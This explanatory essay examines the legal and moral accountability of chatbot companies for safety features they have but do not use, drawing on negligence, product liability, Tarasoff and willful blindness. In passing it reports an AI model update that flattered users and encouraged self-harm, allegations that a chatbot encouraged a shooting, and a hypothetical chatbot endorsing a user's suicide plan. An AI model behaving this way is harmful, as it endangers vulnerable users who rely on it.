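# Should developers be held accountable for safety capabilities their AI systems have but do not use?

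## What is an unused safety capability?

A safety capability is an ability of an AI system, or of software running beside it, that someone could use to detect or prevent harm. Many chatbots have several. The model that writes the replies, or a smaller program that reads the conversation, may be able to identify users who are planning a crime, are twelve years old, or are thinking of suicide. The capability is unused when the company never runs it, has switched it off, or runs it but does not act on the results. Whether the company should be held accountable for harm the capability might have prevented is both a legal and a moral question. It has also become a practical one because injured people and several US states have begun to sue chatbot makers.

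### Four ways to leave a capability unused

Suppose a company called Fernway runs a chatbot with a few million users. One evening a user writes that he has chosen the day he will end his life. The chatbot gives an ordinary, friendly reply, nobody at Fernway does anything, and he dies. Very different events could have led to this outcome.

Perhaps Fernway runs a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message, image or account is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The classifier flagged the message and queued it for human review, but staff had stopped working through the queue months before, which makes this a case of an ignored flag.

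Or perhaps Fernway has a shelved tool that would replace the chatbot's usual reply with a helpline number and alert a trained reviewer. Its engineers finished the tool and it worked in tests, but Fernway either never released it or switched it off after users complained.

Another possibility, the high threshold, is that the classifier was running and staff answered every alert, but Fernway had set the bar for an alert so high that most people in real danger did not trigger one.

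Finally, Fernway may have had no classifier and no tool, but the general model behind its chatbot would have identified this person as at risk if an engineer had shown it the conversation and asked. Nobody asked, so this was a latent capability, meaning an ability that a general model has although nobody built it as a safety tool or has asked the model to use it.

A classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1, and any company that uses one to make decisions has to choose a threshold, the score above which it acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, uses spam as its example. With a threshold of 0.5, emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the second does.

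In this example, Fernway's classifier scores ten messages, four of them from people in real danger. Those four score 0.97, 0.84, 0.66 and 0.38. The other six come from people such as a novelist, a nursing student and someone quoting a song, and they score 0.91, 0.72, 0.51, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.03. A false alarm is a flagged message from someone who is not in danger.

| Threshold | Messages flagged | People in danger found | False alarms | People in danger missed |
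|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Raising the threshold removes both false alarms and true catches, and no setting in the table avoids both false alarms and missed cases. So a threshold of 0.95 is not by itself a sign of neglect. Whether Fernway was neglectful depends partly on what it understood about the three people it was missing and what trade-offs finding them would have required. The example also makes the classifier look better than it would in practice, because the base rate (the share of messages in which the danger is real) is four in ten. Real base rates for suicide or violence are far lower, so false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. Google gives the example of an inbox in which 0.01% of the emails are spam, where treating everything scored above 0.5 as spam gives bad results.

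What Fernway knew differs between the histories. With the ignored flag, it had a record about this user on its servers, though it is a hard legal question whether a record that no human read amounts to knowledge. With the shelved tool, it knew nothing about him but knew it had a way of finding people like him. With the high threshold, it had probably seen test results, and so had a rough idea of how many such people it would miss. With the latent capability, it may have known none of this, and its engineers might be surprised to learn what their model could do.

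The drawbacks of acting differ from case to case. Reading a queue means paying reviewers. Turning on a finished tool takes little engineering, but it brings back whatever problem led Fernway to shelve it. Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.95 to 0.5 finds two more people in danger but adds three false alarms, and for each false alarm a reviewer may read a stranger's private conversation for nothing. The burden of using the latent capability has no obvious limit. Fernway could have its model check every conversation for suicide risk, but the same model could also check for fraud, domestic abuse, gambling addiction and many other dangers. Anyone who argues that Fernway had to check for suicide risk needs to explain why it did not have to check for the rest.

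The histories in which Fernway knew most are also, roughly, the easiest to prove. A flag leaves a timestamped log entry. A shelved tool leaves code, test reports and, very likely, emails about why the company shelved it. A threshold is a number in a settings file, which means little without the scores of the messages that fell below it. A latent capability may leave no trace. An outsider has to run the model after the death and argue that it would have performed as well before, and a prompt written with hindsight can make the model look more capable than it would have been in ordinary use.

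### Negligence and product liability

The dead man's family would probably sue Fernway for negligence, for selling a defective product, or for both. Negligence concerns careless conduct. The family would have to prove it more likely than not that Fernway owed the user a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for someone's safety), that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award compensation for that kind of harm. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) explains how American courts would apply these elements to AI companies. English law requires much the same elements, and the law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, sees no conceptual reason why they could not apply to harm from AI.

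Defendants seldom contest duty, according to Choi, because modern courts define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But there are exceptions, and unused safety capabilities fall close to them. A passerby has no duty to rescue a stranger, and in general nobody has a duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless there is a special relationship or the defendant made the danger worse. The family's complaint is that Fernway failed to step in. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made this argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it had no duty to warn.

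Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. Choi explains that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, and that following industry practice is not enough if the whole industry is lagging. But a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. This separates Fernway's histories, because reading one's own alerts is hardly cutting-edge, whereas a new method for drawing a latent capability out of a general model might well be. Choi also thinks that customary care, the standard courts use for physicians and lawyers, may suit AI better while methods are changing fast. It compares the defendant's conduct with what practitioners actually do. If no rival of Fernway's asks its model about each user's safety, Fernway's failure to ask would not be a breach under customary care, but it might be under reasonable care.

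A claim can fail on causation even when the developer was clearly careless. The family must show that the man would have lived but for Fernway's failure, and Choi notes that a developer may reply that additional safety measures would not have prevented the injury. The man might have ignored the helpline number, for example, or his message might have scored 0.38, in which case even a more cautious threshold of 0.5 would have missed it. The harm must also be a sufficiently foreseeable result of the conduct, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. An intervening act by someone else, such as a user attacking a third person with what he has learned, can break the chain of causation.

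Product liability starts from the product rather than its makers' conduct. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the defects that American courts recognize. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that is not obvious. For design defects, most courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. A stricter test, not widely adopted, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the benefits and reduces the danger.

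This kind of claim fits the shelved tool very well, since Fernway itself built the alternative design, but it fits the ignored flag poorly, because the software did what its designers intended and the fault lay with people who stopped reading. The contrast between the doctrines is limited, however. Choi observes that most of product liability law now rests on notions of reasonableness close to those of negligence.

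American courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because product liability traditionally does not cover services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a federal court in Florida allowed a design-defect claim against a chatbot company to proceed. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to them. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

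The European Union's new directive on defective products counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. An injured person can ask a court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds, and the court may lighten the burden of proof where proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult. Access to evidence could decide a case about a shelved tool, because all traces of the tool are inside the company.

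### Forms of accountability

Both of these claims are forms of civil liability, in which the company pays the person it injured. The state, by contrast, can impose a regulatory penalty even if nobody was harmed. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence. Fines under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025).

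American states can also sue a company over what it told the public. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in the same week as five private suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) identify unfounded claims of safety as the states' primary charge. On that theory, a company that advertises a protection but leaves it switched off could be liable even if it never had a duty to build it.

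Criminal liability punishes the company or its staff for an offense, and it requires stronger proof than civil liability. Florida is pursuing OpenAI both criminally and civilly over the university shooting and related concerns. Its prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on the theory that whoever aids or counsels a crime is as responsible as the perpetrator (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*), and the state filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. Aiding a crime ordinarily requires intending to help it happen, and it is hard to see how an unread queue could prove that intent. Florida's attorney general has since proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage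 in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*).

Moral blame is distinct from all of these. Imagine that Fernway ignored two flags on the same night, and that one user died while the other called his sister and recovered. The staff behaved identically toward both men, but negligence law covers only the first case, since risky conduct without injury is not actionable, in Choi's words, "even if it is reprehensible." Sharkey recalls that strict product liability arose so that a manufacturer could be liable for a defect even after taking all reasonable care, so a manufacturer may also owe money without deserving blame.

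### Developers, deployers and released models

Fernway has so far both developed and deployed its chatbot, but separate organizations often do these jobs. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider." The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A clinic that offers Fernway's chatbot to its patients is therefore a deployer, but a teenager who talks to it at home is not. If Fernway built the chatbot on a larger laboratory's model, Fernway is also a "downstream provider."

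A safety capability can go unused at several points. The laboratory might supply a self-harm classifier that Fernway never connects, or Fernway might pass alerts to a clinic where nobody reads them. The Justice Speakers Institute notes that negligence law can divide fault among developer, deployer and user. Sharkey adds that courts apply product liability to makers of components as well as finished goods, so the laboratory may be liable even if another company sold the chatbot.

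Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model itself can monitor usage, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of these things for a downloaded copy. The conversations never pass through the developer's computers, so it cannot flag messages or leave flagged ones unreviewed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from Z.AI, a developer of such models, states that developers lose the ability to trace a model's ultimate use.

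Releasing a classifier with a model's weights helps only users who want to use it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that anyone who has the model can trivially disable external filters. They also compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

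Such a developer has control mostly before release. Casper and colleagues discuss precautions it can take then, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, testing how easily others could strip the safeguards, or giving partial access first and watching for unexpected uses. A claim against the developer would therefore rest on precautions it did not take at that stage. Later events can weaken or strengthen the claim. Choi thinks that if third parties have retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior, the developer has a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator may keep a duty to warn or to build safeguards once it learns that people are retraining its model to produce sexual images of children. A developer can learn that from a police report or a newspaper without monitoring anyone.

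## Does being able to prevent harm create a duty to prevent it?

The common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States, England and Canada, generally doesn't require people to prevent harm just because they can. A passerby, for example, need not rescue a stranger. Justice Kruger restated this rule for the California Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). If Fernway was only a bystander to its user's death, his family's negligence claim fails because the company owed him no duty, however good its classifier was.

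### The no-duty rule and its exceptions

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a moving car while someone watches from the corner. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid the collision, but the bystander has no obligation to prevent it. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) uses this scene to introduce the distinction lawyers have long drawn between misfeasance (causing harm) and nonfeasance (failing to prevent it). Kruger considers those terms imprecise, since a driver who does not brake has also failed to act. What matters is whether the defendant's conduct as a whole created or increased the risk.

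The rule has survived although judges admit that its results can be morally questionable. The usual justification is that people should be free to decide whether to help a stranger, without fear of a lawsuit. Kruger also notes that it is difficult to say how much unselfishness the law should require, and to make a workable rule for situations in which fifty people might have helped.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets out the rule in section 37 and exceptions in the sections after it. A duty to protect can arise from a statute (section 38), a special relationship with the victim or with the person who poses the danger (sections 40 and 41), or a decision to start helping (section 42). If the defendant created the risk, the ordinary duty of care already applies, so the victim doesn't need an exception.

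A special relationship with the victim, such as an innkeeper's with a guest, gives the victim a right to expect protection. A special relationship with the dangerous person involves an ability to control what that person does. In *Brown*, three athletes whose taekwondo coach had sexually abused them when they were teenagers sued USA Taekwondo and the US Olympic Committee. USA Taekwondo had registered the coach, disciplined him and eventually banned him, and the Court of Appeal considered this enough control to support a duty. The committee could regulate USA Taekwondo, and had put it on probation for its delay in adopting a program against abuse, but the court held that this power gave the committee no special relationship with either the coach or the athletes.

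The state supreme court did not review those two findings, but it approved the method behind them. A court first looks for a special relationship or another source of duty, and it weighs policy considerations only if it finds one. These considerations, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy the burden on the defendant would be, can limit a duty but not create one. This order makes it harder to win a suit against a chatbot company over an unused capability, because a better classifier makes harm more foreseeable, but foreseeability alone does not establish a duty. Justice Bolick of Arizona's highest court similarly held in *Avitia v. Crisis Preparation and Recovery Inc* (2023) that mental health professionals owe a duty to third parties because of their special relationship and public policy, not because harm was foreseeable.

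The exception for undertakings looks more promising. A separate opinion in *Bjerke v. Johnson*, a Minnesota case, quotes an older version, section 324A of the second Restatement. It applies to someone who carelessly provides a service that he should recognize as necessary to protect a third person. The carelessness must also have increased the risk, for example, or the victim must have come to harm because someone relied on the service. The test is nearly the same when the service protects the person who receives it.

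Fernway set up a queue to find people in danger, but its staff later stopped reading it. If the man who died never knew about the queue, he cannot have relied on it, and Fernway can argue that he was no worse off than if it had never existed. The family would have a stronger case if Fernway had told users that staff reviewed such messages, or if it had told a clinic this and the clinic had then stopped making its own checks.

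### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The debate about chatbots draws mostly on the special relationship between a psychotherapist and a patient. In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. According to the later complaint, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff.

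Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered all copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and stopped any further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on 27 October, shortly after her return, he killed her.

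Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. A trial court dismissed the case, but the California Supreme Court allowed the claims against the therapists and the university to proceed. Justice Tobriner, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The therapists' relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though they had none with Tarasoff.

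The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. Tobriner replied that the law requires ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that some unnecessary warnings are "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they may save. The defendants also argued that patients will not speak openly without confidentiality. Tobriner answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but that therapists should disclose threats only when necessary and as discreetly as they can.

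The court's ruling on the police bears most directly on unused capabilities. Moore had told the officers that Poddar was dangerous, and they had held him in custody, so they were as well placed as almost anyone to prevent the killing. But the court found that their knowledge and ability did not give them a duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. A statute separately protected them from liability for releasing him.

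California soon narrowed the therapist's duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a juvenile offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighborhood, without saying which one, and did so within a day of his release. The state supreme court found that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable person. A 1985 statute then limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. This largely removed liability for dangers that a therapist should have noticed but did not. Justice Mosk had opposed that form of liability in *Tarasoff*, and had joined in the result only because the therapists allegedly did predict the killing.

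*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognize no such duty. Washington's rule is broader than California's. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, Justice Fairhurst held that a psychiatrist owed a duty of care to the victims of an outpatient who had expressed homicidal thoughts during nine years of treatment but had never named them as targets.

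### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

According to an article in Fortune (2026), the logic of *Tarasoff* is that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat, and is in a position to address it, may have a legal duty to act. But the duty also depends on a particular kind of relationship, which the campus police in that case lacked even though they had both the knowledge and the position. Leaving out this requirement makes the argument for extending the duty to AI companies look easy. OpenAI denies having such a relationship. In lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it rejects the idea that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

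Suppose another Fernway user writes that he is going to kill his former wife, and gives her name and the day. Fernway's relationship with him differs from a therapist's, because a therapist takes on patients individually, while Fernway supplies software to anyone who opens an account. Courts have hesitated to extend the therapist's duties even to other human counselors. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to hold that a church's pastoral counselors had a duty to refer a suicidal young man to a mental health professional. If a counselor who met someone face to face to talk about his despair had no such duty, a company whose software answers questions on every subject has a good argument that it has none either.

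Fernway has more control over the conversation than a therapist does, since it can change every reply or close the account. The Court of Appeal found that USA Taekwondo had a duty partly because it could ban a coach. But that ban kept the coach away from the competitions where he met his victims, while closing an account only cuts off access to a chatbot. The user may also regain access, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did by opening a second account after she was banned (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

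Another difficulty is deciding how much skill to expect of developers. Under *Tarasoff*, courts judge a therapist against other therapists. Lior asks how developers, or the moderators who review users' conversations, could have the expertise to anticipate violence when trained psychotherapists struggle to do so. One possible answer is that a company can measure how often its classifier is wrong by testing it on thousands of past conversations, which few therapists can do with their own judgment. But a court would still need a standard for which error rates are acceptable, and no established profession supplies one.

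The user in this example has named his target, so Fernway knows whom to warn. Lior points out that many threatening conversations contain no identifiable target, and that general talk of violence is a poor predictor of actual violence. With suicide, the person in danger is the user, who already knows his own intentions, so warning him is pointless. Lior suggests that users could designate an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. A suicide case also depends less on *Tarasoff*, because the company has a direct relationship with the victim. The family would have to show that this relationship gave the victim a right to expect protection, and *Nally* makes that harder in California.

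Confidentiality may not excuse companies from a duty to warn. OpenAI's founder has compared conversations with chatbots to conversations with therapists, which the law protects, but Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, replied that this protection does not necessarily extend to cases of pending harm (Tech Policy Lab, *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?*, 2026). A company that wants the privilege therapists have may therefore also have to accept their duty to warn. Lior thinks that weaker norms of confidentiality for software make such a duty easier to justify, since the company has no strict promise of secrecy to break. That is true of the company's legal obligations, but users may have just as much to lose from disclosure. Lior also warns that an overly broad duty could lead companies to monitor millions of people, far more than any therapist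 sees, and hand sensitive material to governments.

On balance, the comparison is strongest when a classifier flags a threat against a named person, a trained employee reads it and concludes that it is serious, and the company does nothing. Lior describes the Tumbler Ridge case as relatively straightforward because classifiers flagged the content and humans reviewed it. The comparison is weakest for a latent capability, because nobody has determined that anyone is dangerous. A plaintiff would have to argue that the company should have determined this, and California no longer holds even therapists liable for failing to do so.

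### When the chatbot itself contributes to the harm

All this matters only if the company is a bystander. If Fernway's chatbot had helped the suicidal man write a farewell note and told him that his plan made sense, Fernway's own product would have increased the risk. Like the driver, Fernway would then have an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. The unused capability would still matter, but as evidence that Fernway breached that duty, because the company had a practical precaution, a finished tool that would have replaced those replies, and left it off.

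Plaintiffs already use safeguards in this way. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user named Shamblin. The plaintiffs allege that safer designs were feasible, such as refusing or ending conversations about self-harm and escalating more effectively in a crisis, and that effective guardrails were in use elsewhere. They also point to the extensive data OpenAI had accumulated on Shamblin's suicidal thoughts. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, courts should let the case go to a jury even without further evidence of breach. That would make some of these suits easier to bring, because a family with such a case might not have to prove that the company had an unused capability.

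Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a job application and remarks that he will attack his neighbor on Friday, and the chatbot helps only with the application. The chatbot has contributed nothing to the attack. To sue Fernway, the neighbor would have to show a special relationship, an undertaking or some other source of duty. Even conclusive proof from Fernway's logs that its classifier detected the remark would not by itself establish that duty.

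Many real cases fall between these examples. Law360 reports that the woman suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it, while the company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a developer that releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm that he could not have built otherwise. They think the developer is plausibly liable, since the modern trend is to excuse a defendant only when the misuse was unforeseeable. But they add that some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly for social policy reasons, and that states could differ over AI companies in the same way.

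The result may depend on what a judge compares the company's conduct with. In the original example, Fernway's chatbot gave the suicidal man an ordinary, friendly reply. This may have left him no worse off than if he had written in a diary. But without the chatbot he might have talked to his sister, so he may have lost a chance of help. Abraham and Kendrick doubt that there is a bright line between duties to protect people and duties not to harm them. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, abandoning the distinction would not necessarily change who wins. Courts would still have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

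### The moral argument

A company with no legal duty may still have a moral one. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He plainly ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer argues more generally that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do so, even if the victim is far away or other people could also help. Fernway's situation when it ignored the flag looks much like Singer's example, since the company had good reason to think that the queue held messages from people in danger, and reading them would have meant paying reviewers.

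But under Singer's principle, the ability to prevent harm creates a duty only if the sacrifice required is small enough. Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can," meaning that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. If that is right, Fernway had no duty to save users whom no available method could have identified. It does not follow that anyone who can prevent a harm ought to do so. A healthy person can give a kidney to a stranger, and a postal worker can open letters to look for suicide notes, but few people think either is obliged to.

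"Can" is also ambiguous. In one sense anyone can open a combination safe, because anyone can turn the dial to the right numbers, but in another sense a person who does not know the numbers cannot. Similarly, if nobody at Fernway knew what its model could do, Fernway could use the model's latent capabilities only in the first sense.

Ignorance is a poor excuse when the person is to blame for it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight by giving the baby too much oxygen. He does not know the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had kept up with his medical journals. Smith calls this earlier failure to learn the "benighting act" and asks whether he deserves blame only for that or also for the harm he later does in ignorance.

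Applying her distinction to Fernway means looking at how the company decided what to test before the man's death. If its engineers had good reason to suspect that the model could recognize suicidal users, and could have checked in an afternoon, their ignorance is hard to excuse. If nobody in the field had thought of trying, Fernway may have done nothing wrong at any point. A manager who suspects the model has this ability and forbids the test to avoid finding out is more blameworthy than one who never thought of testing for it. The law calls the first manager's conduct willful blindness.

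Privacy makes the chatbot case harder than Singer's pond case. Singer's passerby sees the child without looking for her, but a company can find users in danger only by examining the messages of many people who are not in danger. Critics of Singer also object that his principle demands too much, because there is always another child to save, so anyone who followed it consistently would have little time or money left for their own life. A company that tried to check every conversation for every danger would face a similar problem.

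This second objection has less force for a company than for a person. Fernway has no private life to protect, and it earns money from these conversations. Two of the justifications for the legal rule also apply poorly to Fernway. The freedom to decide whether to help a stranger matters less for a business dealing with its own customers, and there are seldom fifty possible rescuers when only the company can see what a user has written. It is still difficult, however, to say how much help is enough.

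The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the company does with what it finds. A chatbot that recognizes a crisis can change its own reply, such as by offering a helpline number, without any employee reading the message. A call to the police exposes the user to strangers who have power over him, with no benefit if the alarm is false. The moral case for changing the reply is therefore much stronger than the case for reporting the user.

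## What does "knew or should have known" mean?

A company that owes its users a duty of care still does not have to guard against dangers it had no reason to suspect. Lawyers express this limit in the phrase "knew or should have known," which covers both what someone actually knew and what they would have learned had they been as diligent as they ought to have been. "Should have known" is hard to apply to an unused safety capability. The company's own software could have supplied the knowledge with almost no effort or expense, but that alone does not settle whether the company should have known.

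### The ladder of knowledge

American courts recognize several degrees of knowledge, described here from strongest to weakest. Actual knowledge means that a person whose awareness counts as the company's was aware of the fact. Whether software can know something on a company's behalf is a separate question. Willful blindness means believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Recklessness means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and carrying on anyway. Constructive knowledge is what the law attributes to someone who should have known a fact, whether or not they did. In the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), Justice Alito distinguished recklessness from negligence by whether the defendant knew of the risk or only should have known.

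Different claims require different rungs, and proof of a higher rung also satisfies a claim that needs only a lower one.

| What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Typical claims |
|---|---|
| Intent, which is more than knowledge | Aiding a crime, contributory copyright infringement |
| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | Most ordinary crimes, inducing someone to infringe a patent |
| Recklessness | Reckless homicide, and in many states punitive damages |
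| Constructive knowledge | Negligence |
| No knowledge | Strict liability for a manufacturing defect |

Intent is separate from knowledge, because a person can know that harm will follow without wanting it to. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that most criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, but that someone accused of aiding another person's crime must have intended it to succeed. The guide also describes a rare attempt to convict a manufacturer of a reckless crime. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

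The family of Fernway's dead user would need to show only constructive knowledge for a negligence claim. Higher levels of knowledge matter in criminal prosecutions, in claims for punitive damages, and where a legislature has required them by statute, as California did for therapists in 1985.

### Where willful blindness comes from

English courts were treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge by the 1860s. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that nobody may "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. The best-known American version of the doctrine comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). By Jewell's account, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell knew about the compartment but testified that he did not know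 what was in it.

The trial judge told jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he did not know about the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court upheld the conviction. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are not absolutely certain of. Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenting judges, accepted that awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge, but objected that the instruction had not mentioned it. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package, and who decides to take it home without finding out what is inside. The child is consciously avoiding the truth, but he is innocent unless he is aware that the package very probably contains drugs. Kennedy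 also worried that jurors might convict Jewell just because a reasonable man would have searched the car, which is the standard for negligence.

*Deliberate Ignorance*, the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, addresses both objections. The defendant must have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true and must have deliberately avoided learning the truth, and jurors may not convict someone who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish." Prosecutors need not prove that the defendant was trying to create a defense. But a judge may tell jurors that a defendant did not deliberately avoid the truth if her reason for not looking was something else, such as fear for her own safety. A company that kept a classifier off to protect its users' privacy could make a similar argument.

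*Global-Tech* extended the doctrine to a civil dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to American retailers. The fryer it bought was made for a foreign market and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design, and he did not find SEB's patent.

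Alito, writing for eight justices, set out two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Alito rejected that test because a known risk is less than a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could also govern every federal criminal case in which knowledge is at issue.

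### Why an idle classifier is seldom willful blindness

Suppose Fernway has three million users, and one in 10,000 of them is close to suicide in a given week. Fernway can then be confident that about 300 users are in danger. For any particular user, it can be almost as confident that he is not one of them. Willful blindness isn't needed to show that Fernway knew about the 300 as a group, since the company would hardly deny knowing that such people exist. Willful blindness also can't show that Fernway knew the man who died was in danger, because nobody there thought it probable.

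Deliberate avoidance is also difficult to prove. Companies leave software off because it is expensive, it produces false alarms, users complain, or nobody has thought about it. None of these is an attempt to remain ignorant. However, the line between avoiding knowledge and failing to seek it is less sharp than *Global-Tech* suggests, since Jewell only left a compartment shut. An omission may be enough if its purpose was to avoid finding out.

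A manager at Fernway might see early results suggesting that the classifier's threshold misses most people in danger, and cancel the full study because its findings would look bad in court. This would be much closer to willful blindness, but only about the classifier's miss rate. It could be very damaging if Fernway had told the public that its safeguards worked, but it would not show that she knew about the man who died. For that, somebody at Fernway would need to have had a strong suspicion about his account in particular and decided not to open it.

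A limit on alerts can serve the same purpose as a cancelled study. In 2018 federal prosecutors indicted seven people behind Backpage, a website known for prostitution ads. According to Just Security, the prosecutors alleged that Backpage artificially capped the number of alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They used this as evidence of intent to facilitate prostitution, alongside stronger evidence that staff had edited illegal ads and coached advertisers in evading moderation. But a cap like this would also help prove willful blindness, because a company that stops reading alerts after a set number has decided in advance not to learn what the rest contain.

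### General and specific knowledge

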